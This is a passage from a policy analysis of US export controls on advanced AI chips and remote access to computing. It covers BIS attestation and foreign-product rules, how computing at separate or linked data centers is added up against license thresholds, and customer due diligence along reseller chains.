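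The transistor count covers the whole package. The exporter multiplies each die's area by the number of transistors that the manufacturing process can fit into a square millimeter, and adds the results. If the process fits 90 million per square millimeter, a die of 150 square millimeters counts as 13.5 billion. A package with two such dies has 27 billion and passes. A package with three of the same dies has 40.5 billion, so the attestation is impossible and the presumption stands. BIS relies on the company that does the packaging because two companies may each see only half of this calculation.

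The transistor count is a crude measure of AI performance. Apple's M3 Max, a laptop processor, has 92 billion transistors and would fail the test by a wide margin. BIS chose the count because a foundry can check it without trusting the customer or reading the design. The list of approved designers lets companies such as Apple avoid the test, so the rule depends more on whether BIS trusts a chip's designer than on measurements of the chip.

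### Fewer ways out since November 2026

The 2026 remote access rule extends this sorting. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that attestations by the foundry or packaging company no longer help designers that are located in, or have an ultimate parent headquartered in, certain countries. These are the countries that already faced license requirements for advanced chips, plus five that the new rule added. Such designers generally have to be approved or authorized. A separate provision requires a license to every destination for any 3A090.a chip whose designer is neither approved nor authorized.

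The effect on Chinese chip designers could be severe. Under the 2025 rule, a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in an arms-embargoed country cannot join the approved list. If BIS has not relaxed this restriction, a Chinese company that orders a phone processor from TSMC now needs a license, even if the finished chip has far fewer than 30 billion transistors.

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) states that its aim is to oversee companies in certain countries that use advanced factories in third countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes three ways a Chinese company could still get advanced computing power: using foreign foundries, renting computing power abroad, and having chips diverted. The Sophgo case is an example of the first, although Sophgo was openly Chinese. A shell company in Singapore would have been harder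 to recognize, so the new rule looks at both the designer's location and its ultimate parent.

The rule also affects companies that nobody suspects of diversion. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that designers of advanced chips in Israel cannot qualify as authorized, so their supply is disrupted immediately unless BIS has already approved them. In South Korea, the concern is lost orders. 이 (2026), in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, reported that Samsung's foundry and Korean packaging companies had used the attestation route to process orders from third-country designers quickly, and that the United States had cut back that route to stop Chinese buyers from using shell companies.

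Authorized status is still available for now to designers in Taiwan and the partner countries, but BIS meant it to be temporary. From April 13, 2026, a designer would have had to apply for approval and could have relied on authorized status for only 180 days after applying. BIS (2026) postponed this change shortly before it was due to take effect.

### Why a chip stays controlled inside a foreign product

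Much of this trade never touches the United States. A company might have a die made in Taiwan, packaged in Malaysia, mounted on a board in Thailand and sold in a server from Mexico. BIS claims authority over such goods through foreign direct product rules. These apply US export law to certain foreign-made items because of how they were made. They work through three tests, and an item must meet all of them:

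1. The item is of a listed kind, such as a 3A090 chip.
2. Its maker used certain US technology or software, or made it in a plant whose essential equipment derives from them.
3. The destination, buyer or use is one that the particular rule covers.

The second test is easy to meet for advanced chips because BIS considers it extremely difficult to make one without US tools. The third test has been met everywhere since BIS extended the advanced computing version worldwide, and BIS kept that scope when it rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule. A foreign-made 3A090 chip that is subject to US law remains so after someone builds it into a foreign board or server, as National Law Review explains. Items subject to the law don't always need a license.

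The de minimis rule exempts a foreign-made product from US control if controlled US-origin content makes up no more than 25 percent of its value, or 10 percent for a few heavily sanctioned destinations. Suppose a foreign company builds eight US-made accelerators, worth $30,000 each, into a $300,000 server. The US content is 80 percent of the server's value, so the exemption does not apply. If the company builds the same accelerators into a $2 million system, the share is 12 percent, and the ordinary 25 percent threshold would exempt the whole system.

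The 2026 remote access rule removes that possibility for restricted data centers. A company that resells or transfers the system cannot use the exemption if it knows that the system will supply restricted companies with more computing than the rule allows. According to Holland & Knight, having reason to know this at any point in the development, production or use of the foreign product is enough to rule out the exemption. The direct product rule covers chips made abroad, and the de minimis change covers those made in the United States. The de minimis change depends on what the reseller knows, which is a weakness because a company several steps down the supply chain may know little about the final customer.

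### The supercomputer rules of the 1990s

American officials have tried before to control computing that buyers could assemble from parts. In the 1990s they measured computers in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). From 1996, a civilian buyer in China or Russia could get a machine of up to 7,000 MTOPS without a license, and a military buyer could get one of up to 2,000. By then, ordinary computers were becoming parts of larger ones. In 1994, researchers working for NASA had connected 16 personal-computer processors over a standard office network to make a cheap parallel computer, a design that became known as a Beowulf cluster.

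The rules did add up processors, at a discount that depended on how they were connected. If they shared memory, the first counted in full and each of the others at 75 percent. If they were joined by data channels instead, the discount grew when the channels were slower than 20 megabytes per second. The following results are for 16 processors of 500 MTOPS each:

- with shared memory: 500 + 15 × 0.75 × 500 = 6,125 MTOPS
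- with channels of 10 megabytes per second: 500 + 15 × 0.375 × 500 = about 3,313 MTOPS
- over an ordinary local network: no addition, so each machine counts as 500 MTOPS

Officials left networked computers out of the original performance measure because any office full of computers would otherwise have counted as a supercomputer. This was a weakness, since Beowulf clusters used just such networks. In December 2000 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, cited clustering as one reason the controls didn't work in its report *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective*. The government repeatedly raised the limit, to 190,000 MTOPS by 2002, and replaced the measure in 2006. The new measure, used in ECCN 4A003, still adds up only processors that share memory through hardware. 4A003 also covers some equipment specially designed to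 pool the performance of several computers over very fast links, but not ordinary network controllers.

Under the single-chip test in 3A090, BIS doesn't have to predict how a buyer will connect the parts. That works better now than it would have in the 1990s, because few foundries can make a chip with a TPP of 4,800 and such chips differ clearly from those in household goods. In 1994 anyone could buy the processors for a cluster in a shop. If chips of that power become common in ordinary products, BIS will face the same choice between raising the limit and licensing everyday goods. A single-chip test also applies in the same way to ten chips as to ten thousand, which is why the 2026 remote access rule also limits aggregate TPP.

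### Industry's objections

Companies complain most about complexity. After the 2022 rule, commenters told BIS that only a small group of specialists could fully understand it. One estimated that someone would have to analyze or mark tens of millions of affected parts, software and technologies. Smaller companies, in this account, would either break the rules unknowingly or turn down lawful sales to be safe. BIS rejected the claim about specialists but simplified the performance formula and added warning signs to help exporters. It argued that narrow controls are by nature more complicated than broad ones, such as a ban on all trade with a country.

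This defense has some merit, but the rules have since become more complicated. Under the 2025 rule, a foundry must complete a vetting form for each authorized customer, answering questions such as whether anyone seems to be overpaying or whether the final destination is a freight company. BIS placed the reporting on foundries because only a few can make these chips, while they have many customers. It expected 375 more license applications a year, a small number for the whole industry. But it made that estimate before the 2026 changes, which removed attestations that many designers could have used to avoid applying.

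The other main objection is that the controls reach too far and help foreign competitors. A member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that Chinese and other foreign suppliers would replace basic American products. Another commenter said that the 2022 rule had already helped China's materials suppliers. BIS accepted that Chinese suppliers might try to fill the gaps, but said it had targeted key items that China did not make itself. That argument is strongest for advanced dies and high-bandwidth memory, where few companies can supply a substitute, and weakest for boards and network equipment, which many companies make.

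Some companies also argued that their own compliance programs made further rules unnecessary. BIS replied that such programs are designed to follow the rules as written. TSMC had a compliance program and still made the dies that ended up in Huawei's accelerators.

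## How should computing power at separate sites be added up?

A rule that limits computing power must specify which chips to add together, and that choice can matter more than the limit itself. US law now has two counting rules for rented computing. One adds up the chips that restricted companies can use and compares the sum with a fixed threshold. The other depends on whether a restricted company uses more than half of a data center.

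### The fixed threshold

The first test is the threshold of 12 million aggregate TPP in the 2026 remote access rule, which BIS placed in a new section of the EAR, 744.24. It covers access at one data center or across linked data centers. It takes 758 H100s, at 15,832 TPP each, to exceed the threshold, or 334 of NVIDIA's newer B200s, at about 36,000 TPP each.

In 100 days at 30 percent utilization, 758 H100s could perform about 2 × 10²⁴ operations. That is four times the computation used to train Covenant-72B, about a tenth of that used for GPT-4 and less than half a percent of that used for Grok 4. A restricted company that stays below the threshold at one data center can therefore train a useful model, but not one close to the frontier.

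The threshold counts only the chips that restricted companies can use, whatever the size of the data center. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) describes a broader license requirement, which applies to covered items destined for a data center that exceeds the threshold. Read literally, that includes a new server for a French hospital that rents space in the same building. This gives operators a reason to serve restricted companies from separate facilities, which Morrison Foerster suggests they consider.

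The count also continues after delivery. BIS treats a change to a prohibited use as a transfer within the country, which needs a license even if the hardware stays where it is. For example, a data center that rented 700 H100s (11.1 million TPP) to a Chinese developer in January and another 100 in March would cross the threshold in March. Whoever has the chips at that point must get the license, even an operator that took no part in importing them.

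Data centers that already provided a "significant volume" of computing to restricted companies have until February 17, 2027 to obtain a license if they want to continue. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer points out that the rule does not define "significant volume". WilmerHale thinks BIS probably means the 12 million threshold.

### The majority test

The second test comes from an older provision, section 744.23, which since October 2023 has required a license for advanced chips that are "for" a restricted company. In the introduction to the 2026 rule, BIS says that chips can be "for" a company that never receives them. According to Holland & Knight, this includes a company that is a data center's only remote user or that accounts for more than half of the data center's "total compute".

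BIS also says the provision has always had this meaning, and it advises companies that have violated it to report themselves. Lawyers have objected. The 2023 rule did not expressly mention computing sold as a service, according to National Law Review, and many companies in China and Southeast Asia believed such rentals were lawful. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past deployments contestable. The majority test therefore has a weaker legal basis than the fixed threshold, which is in the regulation.

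The majority test appears to have no minimum size, so six chips out of ten would meet it. The result also depends on chips the restricted company never uses. If a company rents 600 chips at a site with 1,000, its share is 60 percent. If the operator then installs 300 more for other customers, the share falls to 46 percent, although the company has the same computing power.

BIS's phrase "total compute" could mean the chips installed or the work they do. A customer with 400 of a site's 1,000 chips has a minority of the capacity but may do most of the computing if the other 600 are often idle. BIS also doesn't say whether the total should include linked sites. If it should, a company with 600 of the 1,000 chips at one site and none at a linked site of the same size would have only 30 percent of the total.

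### What makes data centers "linked"

The fixed threshold depends on the definition of linked data centers in section 744.24(d)(2). Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer summarizes these as facilities whose physical or digital network connections let them work together by sharing resources, balancing workloads and replicating data. According to WilmerHale's quotation of the rule, they do so "as a unified whole".

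Sharing resources might mean that a job at one site can use chips or storage at another. Balancing workloads means sending jobs to whichever site has room, and replicating data means keeping the same files in several places. Large cloud providers commonly do all three among their own sites, so they will often have to add up the computing power of those sites.

Adding linked sites together also affects customers with no interest in large training runs. Suppose a Chinese software company runs a customer-service chatbot on 100 H100s in each of eight cities, all rented from the same provider, so that users get quick answers. Each site provides about 1.6 million TPP, but if the provider moves work among the sites, they count as a single site with 12.7 million TPP.

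The rule's one exclusion would not help this company. It covers computing used only for commercial recommender systems, which rank products or posts for users, and does not apply to systems that generate new content.

### Three worked cases

The two tests can give opposite answers. In each of the following cases, a developer headquartered in China rents H100s in a third country.

| Chips rented | Aggregate TPP | Share of each site | Over 12 million? | Over half? |
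|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 of the 1,000 at one site | 9.5 million | 60% | No | Yes |
| 800 of the 10,000 at one site | 12.7 million | 8% | Yes | No |
| 500 of the 5,000 at each of two unrelated providers | 7.9 million each, 15.8 million together | 10% | Only if the sites are linked | No |

The first developer has too few chips for the fixed threshold, but it dominates the site. BIS seems to reason that a data center that mainly serves one company is close to being that company's own, whoever holds the title. The second developer is a minor customer of a very large site, so only the fixed threshold applies to it.

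The third developer has the most computing power but may trigger neither test. If it rented the same 1,000 chips from one provider with two linked sites, the total of 15.8 million would clearly be over the threshold. The legal result depends on who owns the sites and how they are connected, even though the developer gets nearly the same thing either way.

### Can a customer's own software link two sites?

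Suppose the third developer uses low-communication training, so the two sites each train their own copy of a model and exchange updates about every 38 minutes. The providers have no agreement with each other. Only the internet and the developer's program connect their sites.

One can reasonably argue that these sites are linked. The definition includes digital connections, and the developer's program divides the work between the sites and keeps copies of the same weights at both. BIS says the rule should stop companies from using remote computing to get around the chip controls, a purpose that has little to do with who wrote the software.

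The argument against it is that the wording describes what the facilities do. Neither provider can send a job to the other or use the other's spare chips, so it is hard to say that the facilities operate "as a unified whole". Nearly every data center also has an internet connection over which a customer could coordinate work. If that were enough to make facilities "linked", the word would apply to almost all the data centers in the world and exclude almost nothing.

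A middle reading would treat two sites as linked only while a customer runs one job across them. That avoids the absurd result, but a site's legal status would depend on software that its operator may never see. The license requirement applies only to a party with "knowledge", and the law firms describe customer checks on ownership and control but do not mention checks on where else a customer rents. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable. A provider that helped its customer connect the sites would probably have knowledge, but one that only rented out 500 chips probably would not.

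How often the sites synchronize matters less than whether they must do all three activities. The developer's program clearly replicates data, since both sites start each round from the same weights. If each site has a fixed half of the examples, the program balances workloads only loosely. Neither site uses the other's chips. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer and Morrison Foerster both join the three activities with "and", which suggests that linked sites must do all of them. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) has "or replicate data" instead. Under that wording, exchanging weights might be enough, but so might a nightly backup, unless the phrase "as a unified whole" excludes it.

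Under the better reading of the present definition, unrelated providers are not linked merely because a customer trains one model on both. That is a poor result for a rule about computing power, because an exchange every 38 minutes can combine the work of two sites almost as well as an exchange every second. A definition based on whether the sites contribute to the same set of weights would make the frequency of exchanges irrelevant. BIS is accepting comments until January 19, 2027, and Morrison Foerster names how sites are added together as a key issue to raise.

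### Other gaps in the sum

Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer also asks whether the computing of separate restricted customers should be added up, which the rule doesn't make clear. Suppose three unrelated Chinese companies each rent 300 H100s at the same site. Each has 4.7 million TPP, and together they have 14.2 million. Some law firms describe the threshold as applying to what "companies" receive, others to what "a company" receives. If the three count together, a sale to the third can create a license requirement that affects the first two. If they count separately, a data center could serve only small Chinese customers without reaching the threshold, and no single customer would have a majority either.

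Access through an intermediary is even harder to measure. Computing can count as "for" a restricted company when another customer uses it to train models for that company, or merely to provide models to it. A Singaporean developer might rent 5,000 H100s, about 79 million TPP, and earn 5 percent of its revenue from Chinese clients. Counting all its chips would put it far over the threshold, while counting 5 percent of them would give about 4 million TPP, well below it. The second figure is closer to what the Chinese clients receive, but counting this way would let a developer train a large model for a Chinese company and lower the count by taking on other business.

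Cloud providers also don't always assign specific chips to customers. Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) points out that customers may share resources and that workloads may move between connected facilities. A restricted company might use no more than 500 chips at once from a shared pool of 2,000. Its total would be 7.9 million TPP if "access" means the computing power it uses, or 31.7 million if "access" means what it could use. An operator could remove this ambiguity by capping the customer's use in both the contract and the software. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer advises companies to document whatever method they choose.

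Because TPP does not account for how long chips run, 2,000 H100s rented for one hour exceed the threshold, while 700 rented for a year do not. Chip-hours would measure training better, but an operator would know only afterwards that a customer had exceeded a chip-hour limit. With a limit on the rate of computing, the operator knows in advance how much it may rent out.

### Yearly allowances and country caps

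The AI Diffusion Rule counted the computing power delivered to a recipient, not the computing power it could access. One of the rule's exceptions let a supplier ship without a license as long as the recipient got no more than 26.9 million TPP in a calendar year, or about 1,700 H100s. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), the limit applied to the year's total regardless of the number of shipments, so a recipient could not get more by splitting its orders.

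WilmerHale calls the new threshold of 12 million TPP notably low and compares it with this allowance, which was more than twice as large. But the allowance reset every January, so a company that used it fully for three years would have received about 5,100 H100s, or 81 million TPP. The new threshold never resets, but it counts only computing power that restricted companies can use.

The AI Diffusion Rule also capped the total for most countries outside a group of close allies at 790 million TPP each for 2025 through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Dividing chips among more companies doesn't change a national total, but deliveries under the yearly allowance did not count toward the cap. Thirty recipients that each used the full allowance would have received 807 million TPP in one year, more than the country's cap for all three years.

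Honest importers bore much of the burden of the caps. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) describes companies in the same country racing for a shared quota. A hospital network that applied late could have lost its chance because unrelated companies had ordered first. Companies that passed a special security review could get more than six times the amount otherwise allowed for their entire country, which favored large operators that could afford the review.

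Another program added up computing power by owner. It let approved cloud companies from the United States and certain allies build data centers abroad without a license for each one. Each company had to keep at least 75 percent of its controlled chips in that group of countries and could put no more than 7 percent in any one country outside it. The regulation, as CustomsMobile reproduces it, counted the total TPP owned by a company, its parents and its subsidiaries. A company with 200,000 H100s could thus have placed up to 50,000 outside the group, with at most 14,000 in any one country, no matter how many buildings or subsidiaries it used. The 2026 remote access rule abolished the program, the caps and the yearly allowance.

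BIS still uses a national total only in its January 2026 limit on shipments of each approved chip to China and Macau. Dividing an order among several Chinese buyers does not change that total.

### A much lower threshold

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Aaron Scher and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty to stop any country from building AI far more capable than people. Its threshold for registering hardware is 16 H100-equivalents, or about 253,000 TPP. That is 1/47 of the American threshold, and two ordinary eight-chip servers are enough to reach it.

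The treaty's registration threshold is low because the treaty forbids some training to everyone, and enforcing that requires knowing where nearly all the capable hardware is. The American rule is meant to deny large amounts of computing to certain companies, so it can leave out small amounts. In the earlier example of 40 universities with 25 H100s each, every university would exceed the treaty's threshold, so an inspector could at least find all 1,000 chips. Under the American rule, none of the 40 sites comes close to 12 million TPP, even if a Chinese company uses all 1,000 chips.

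The drawback is a far larger number of registrants, including many university departments and small firms. Registration is less burdensome than licensing, since owners report their hardware and can keep using it. But an authority with tens of thousands of entries needs staff to check them, or the register will list only what honest owners have declared.

A lower threshold makes it harder, but still possible, to stay under the limit by splitting computing power across sites. Rahman (2026) finds that sets of hardware that each fall below registration thresholds can together exceed training thresholds, but at a rising cost.

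### What bank reporting shows about splitting

Banks have dealt with a similar problem for decades. In the United States they must report cash transactions above $10,000 to the Treasury. A customer with $18,000 could avoid the report by making two deposits of $9,000, so the law doesn't rely on the threshold alone.

If a bank knows that several deposits on the same day are by or for the same person, it must treat them as one, even when they were made at different branches. The rule on linked data centers similarly makes a provider add up the computing power of its connected sites.

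The bank's total does not include deposits at other banks, but the law forbids customers from splitting up cash transactions to avoid a report. This crime, known as structuring, applies even if the money is legal and each bank has followed the rules. Banks must also report suspicious patterns below $10,000, and all the reports go to one office in the Treasury, which can find patterns that span several banks.

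In the third worked case, the duty on the customer and the common office are missing. The EAR prohibit actions taken with intent to evade them, but a developer could answer that it obeyed a limit that applies to each data center separately, and that staying below a limit is not evasion. A specific rule against dividing an order to avoid a license would remove that defense. The rule would be hard to enforce against a company in China, though the authorities could refuse further exports to its providers once they had been warned.

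Banking also shows how such a rule can harm honest people. Some small businesses frequently deposit less than $10,000 in cash because their insurance covers only that much on the premises, or for other ordinary reasons. In 2017 the Treasury's inspector general for tax found that most of the structuring seizures it reviewed involved legally earned money, and two years later Congress restricted such seizures. Companies likewise rent from several cloud providers to get better prices or to keep working during an outage. A rule against splitting should therefore require proof of intent to evade the threshold, beyond the use of more than one provider.

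Splitting computing power between sites, unlike splitting a cash deposit, can reduce the useful total. Two groups of 500 chips at different sites may train a single model a little more slowly than 1,000 chips in one building, and the loss tends to grow with the number of sites. Even without this loss, a restricted company that wanted to match Grok 4's training in 100 days would need roughly 250 allotments of 12 million TPP. Splitting is therefore a more serious problem for rules about moderately capable models than for rules about frontier models. Inference has no comparable loss because the sites don't have to work together.

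### Comparing the counting rules

| Count by | Catches | Misses | Cost to honest users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site | Large clusters in one place | The same chips in two buildings | Low, since operators know what they have installed |
| Link | One provider's connected sites | Unrelated sites that only a customer's software joins | Moderate, and it affects customers who use many cities for speed |
| Owner | All the chips of a corporate group | Rented chips and groups of small owners | Moderate, mostly for large companies |
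| Customer | Rentals from several providers | Customers who cooperate or hide who owns them | High, since someone must combine private business records |
| Training run | All the hardware that works on one model | Inference, and runs that nobody reports | High for developers, low for other customers |

An operator can count by site or by link from its own records, so these counts are suitable for triggering operators' duties, such as checking a customer or applying for a license. But they are poor measures of how much computing power a customer has. In the worked cases, they give 9.5 million TPP for the developer with 600 chips and 7.9 million for the one with 1,000.

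Counting computing power by owner made sense when companies trained models on their own machines. It is still a good way to limit where a large cloud company builds, as the AI Diffusion Rule did. But it misses developers that rent all their computing power, the customers the 2026 remote access rule is aimed at.

A count by customer fits the purpose of that rule best. It would add up the 1,000 chips in the third case whether the developer used them for one model, ten models or inference. It would also remove the need to decide whether software can link two sites. But no provider can make the calculation alone. Either the customer has to declare its other rentals or the providers have to report to a common office, and both are burdensome if they apply to everyone. A minimum size would reduce that burden. If providers reported only restricted companies that rent more than one eight-chip server,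 they could ignore nearly all their customers, and a restricted company would need at least about 95 providers to assemble 12 million TPP without being reported. The count would still miss a customer that concealed its ownership.

Counting by training run is the only one of the five methods that works for the 40 universities, which have different owners and no common customer. It can also include chips that work on the model at different times. The developer or coordinator has to supply the information, because a provider usually can't tell whether a job is part of a larger run. The rule would also need to define when one run ends and another begins, since developers often continue training an existing model for months. It could still exempt small projects. A threshold of 12 million TPP per run would have exempted both INTELLECT-1, whose hardware amounted to 1.8 million TPP, and Covenant-72B,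 which was trained on machines that probably amounted to about 5 million at a time.

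## Who must check the customer when computing is rented in pieces?

Any limit on rented computing depends on someone finding out who the customer is. For years, US export law gave cloud providers little reason to ask. According to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS concluded in a January 2009 advisory opinion that providing computing capacity through a grid or cloud was not subject to the EAR, and it reaffirmed this in 2014. BIS also took the view that foreigners could use software on an American server without an export taking place, as long as they could not download it and received no code, license key or controlled technology.

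BIS gave this advice before anyone trained large language models. After the chip controls of 2022 and 2023, it left a large gap in the rules. A Chinese company needed a license to install one H100 in its Singapore office, but under the old advice it could rent a thousand of them nearby without one.

### Early attempts to require checks

In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) proposed that American cloud providers verify the identity of foreign customers who open or hold accounts. The proposal relied on the president's emergency economic powers, so it did not depend on whether renting out computing power is an export. National Law Review compares the checks to those banks carry out. Providers and their foreign resellers would also have had to report foreigners they knew to be training large models that could help with cyberattacks.

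The 2023 executive order behind this reporting duty set a provisional test for such models. Training had to use more than 10²⁶ operations, on a cluster in a single data center with a peak of at least 10²⁰ operations per second. That peak is equivalent to between 50,000 and 100,000 H100s, depending on the bit length. A developer could have avoided the test by dividing a run of the same size between two sites that were each below that peak. BIS appears never to have finalized the proposal, and President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025.

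The AI Diffusion Rule dealt better with divided training. In it, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) required operators of approved data centers to get authorization before training the most advanced closed models, "in whole or in part", as a rented service for a company headquartered outside a group of allied countries, so an operator that did only a tenth of the training would also have needed authorization. The rule allowed fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, up to 25 percent of the operations that went into the original. BIS never enforced these requirements.

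When BIS dropped the rule in May 2025, it issued a policy statement on training for restricted companies. An exporter might need a license to supply a foreign cloud provider if it knew that the provider would train models for such companies and that the models would serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. The same applied to a provider that used chips it already had for such training. In guidance that month, BIS also directed exporters' attention to data centers above 10 megawatts, according to National Law Review (2026). Ten megawatts can run roughly 7,000 H100s with their cooling, about nine times the number that now triggers a license requirement when restricted companies use them.

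In January 2026, BIS made customer checks a condition of licenses to sell the H200 to China. Elsewhere, companies largely decided how thorough their checks would be. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) described a bargain in which data centers got access to controlled chips and were expected to carry out "risk-based" diligence in return.

Congress has considered giving BIS explicit power over remote access. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22, according to *BIS Export Policy Shift* (2026), a blog post by the data center contractor Introl. The bill had not become law as of mid-November, according to WilmerHale. If the Senate does not pass it before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

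### What a chip seller must find out

The 2026 remote access rule puts the main duty on whoever sells or transfers the chips. To show that it has no "knowledge" of a restricted use, the seller must obtain information on how the data center checks its customers and be able to give it to BIS. If the seller lacks that information, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a restricted use.

The checks must cover whether anyone in Macau or an arms-embargoed country owns or controls a customer, directly or indirectly. National Law Review reports that BIS wanted to stop companies from using restructurings and spinoffs to avoid the rule. The ownership check is broader than the license requirement, which depends on where the customer or its ultimate parent is headquartered. If a man in Shenzhen owns 30 percent of a Singaporean startup, the data center has to find this out, even though the startup may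 not be a restricted company. Holland & Knight suspects that BIS is reading "ultimate parent" to include control as well as ownership, in which case a minority owner with enough votes could make the startup restricted.

Access through an intermediary also counts, even if the intermediary only provides models to a restricted company. A literal reading could include a French developer that sells an ordinary chatbot subscription to a Chinese bank. BIS probably had larger arrangements in mind, but it has not said how much business with restricted companies is enough to count.

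According to National Law Review, a seller that ships without a license must tell the buyer that a later change to a restricted use will need BIS's authorization, and that the buyer must follow BIS's guidance on customer checks. BIS can also require a license for particular items and destinations by notifying a company, regardless of what the company already knows.

An exporter must file a report with BIS to use the exclusion for recommender systems. But the exporter can't observe whether an online shop that uses the chips to rank products also uses them to write product descriptions. A data center that rents out whole machines often can't either, so the report will usually repeat what the customer said.

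The rule covers exports and transfers within foreign countries, so by its terms it doesn't apply to computing rented from a data center in the United States, according to National Law Review. The 2024 proposal would have required American providers to check their customers. Without it, a data center in Japan may have to investigate a Chinese customer more thoroughly than a data center in Virginia would.

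### One order and four companies

Suppose an American server maker sells 1,000 H100s to a data center operator in Japan. The operator leases 900 of them to a Dutch reseller, which rents 800 to an Irish software company. The Irish company uses them to train a model for a client headquartered in Shanghai. The 800 chips total 12.7 million TPP, all "for" a restricted company, so the original sale needed a license if the server maker knew the chips would be used this way.

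| Company | What it learns from its normal business | What it would have to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Server maker | The buyer, the address and the number of chips | Who the operator's customers are and who owns them |
| Data center operator | The reseller's identity, the chips leased, and total power use and network traffic | Who rents from the reseller |
| Reseller | The Irish company's account, payments and hours of use | Who the model is for |
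| Irish software company | The Shanghai client and the purpose of the model | Nothing |

National Law Review says the rule requires the seller to check two layers of customers: its own customers and their customers. In this order, those checks reach only the Dutch reseller, which has no Chinese owner. The rule's note on customer checks refers to the data center's customers, but the restriction also covers indirect access further down the chain. A careful server maker would therefore ask the operator to get the same information from resellers and to require them by contract to get it from their own customers.

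The reseller may have no direct duty under the rule, since it neither sells nor possesses the chips. The 2024 proposal named resellers. Under the present rule, resellers will check their customers mainly because operators require it, and an operator with spare capacity to sell has a reason not to require it.

The chain can have more companies in the middle. When BIS wrote the AI Diffusion Rule, it recognized that one company might own the data center, others might provide its physical and digital security, and still others might own the servers or use the computing, according to Mondaq. The company that holds the customer records may then not be the one that bought the chips.

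The Irish company might also sign its Shanghai client six months after the chips arrive. In that case, the server maker's answers would have been correct when it shipped. The operator would now need a license, but the Irish company would be the only one of the four that knew what had changed, and it may never have heard of the rule. An operator could require its customers to report such changes and reserve the right to cut them off. That would at least give the Irish company a reason to ask its lawyers before signing.

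### Does BIS have the authority?

BIS calls the new control a "logical extension" of the existing ones, which is reasonable for chip sales. Export law has long made licenses depend on what the buyer will do with an item, such as whether a pump will go into a chemical weapons plant. Asking who will use a chip's computing power is the same kind of question.

The claim is weaker when the chips are already installed and the operator takes on a new customer. BIS treats this as an in-country transfer, which the EAR define as a change in end use or end user within the same foreign country. A cloud customer can fit that definition. But if renting a chip makes the customer its end user, it is hard to see why BIS told providers in 2009 and 2014 that the service was outside the EAR. According to Legal 500, the new rule narrows that position without entirely overturning it.

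BIS's support for the Remote Access Security Act is one sign of earlier doubts about its authority. Another comes from Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, who told the Hindustan Times that the Commerce Department had considered licensing computing power as early as the mid-2000s, until its legal office decided that the department lacked the authority. Fedasiuk supports the new rule, so he had no obvious reason to invent a problem with it. In announcing the rule, BIS made the unusual statement that the rule was written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that the agencies disagreed about issuing it.

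The 90-day period for existing services is the provision with the least support. A data center that keeps serving the same Chinese customer with the same chips has not exported anything or changed how it uses them. WilmerHale notes that BIS does not identify the prohibition that a license would lift. BIS says operators that continue without a license after February 17, 2027 may "face future export restrictions". This sounds more like a warning that they will get no new chips than a penalty for using the old ones. The warning may be enough to deter operators that have to replace their hardware every few years.

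A court may not settle the question soon. Congress exempted export control decisions from most of the usual procedures for challenging an agency, so a company might have to wait until BIS penalizes it and then argue in its defense that BIS lacked the authority. Few companies that depend on BIS for licenses will want to take that risk.

### Were large rentals already illegal?

The majority test rests on the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) claim that its 2023 control on chips "for" a restricted company always covered some rentals. The word "for" partly supports that claim. If a Chinese company orders a data center in Malaysia, pays for it in advance and uses all of it, the chips are for that company in any ordinary sense. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) gives the purpose of that year's rules as limiting China's ability to modernize its military with American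 technology, and such a data center would undermine that purpose.

But what BIS told companies at the time suggests otherwise. It left the 2009 and 2014 opinions in place, and its May 2025 statement on training for restricted companies tied the license requirement to military intelligence and weapons of mass destruction. An exporter reading that statement could reasonably conclude that training a shopping assistant for a Chinese retailer was allowed. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) likewise reports that restricted companies had been able to rent computing power abroad.

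BIS guidance of May 31, 2026 makes the matter more confusing. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that the license requirement for companies headquartered in China predates the AI Diffusion Rule, so BIS's decision not to enforce that rule never suspended the requirement. In the same guidance, BIS told "bona fide" data center operators that, until further notice, they did not have to stop using or servicing their chips. BIS did not define "bona fide", as Rosenbaum and Levitt point out. It limited the assurance to operators whose activities were otherwise consistent with the EAR, so it can now argue that an operator with mainly Chinese customers never qualified, which operators were unlikely to foresee when they read the guidance that summer.

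Civil penalties can reach twice the value of a transaction, and a seller that knew the facts but misunderstood the law can still be liable. BIS advises companies to disclose past violations, but this is a difficult choice for a company with a large Chinese customer. Disclosure usually reduces the penalty, but it also gives BIS the evidence for its disputed claim. American courts can refuse to enforce a penalty when an agency gave no fair notice of what its rule required, and BIS's record on rentals would make lack of notice a serious defense.

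### The rentals behind the rule

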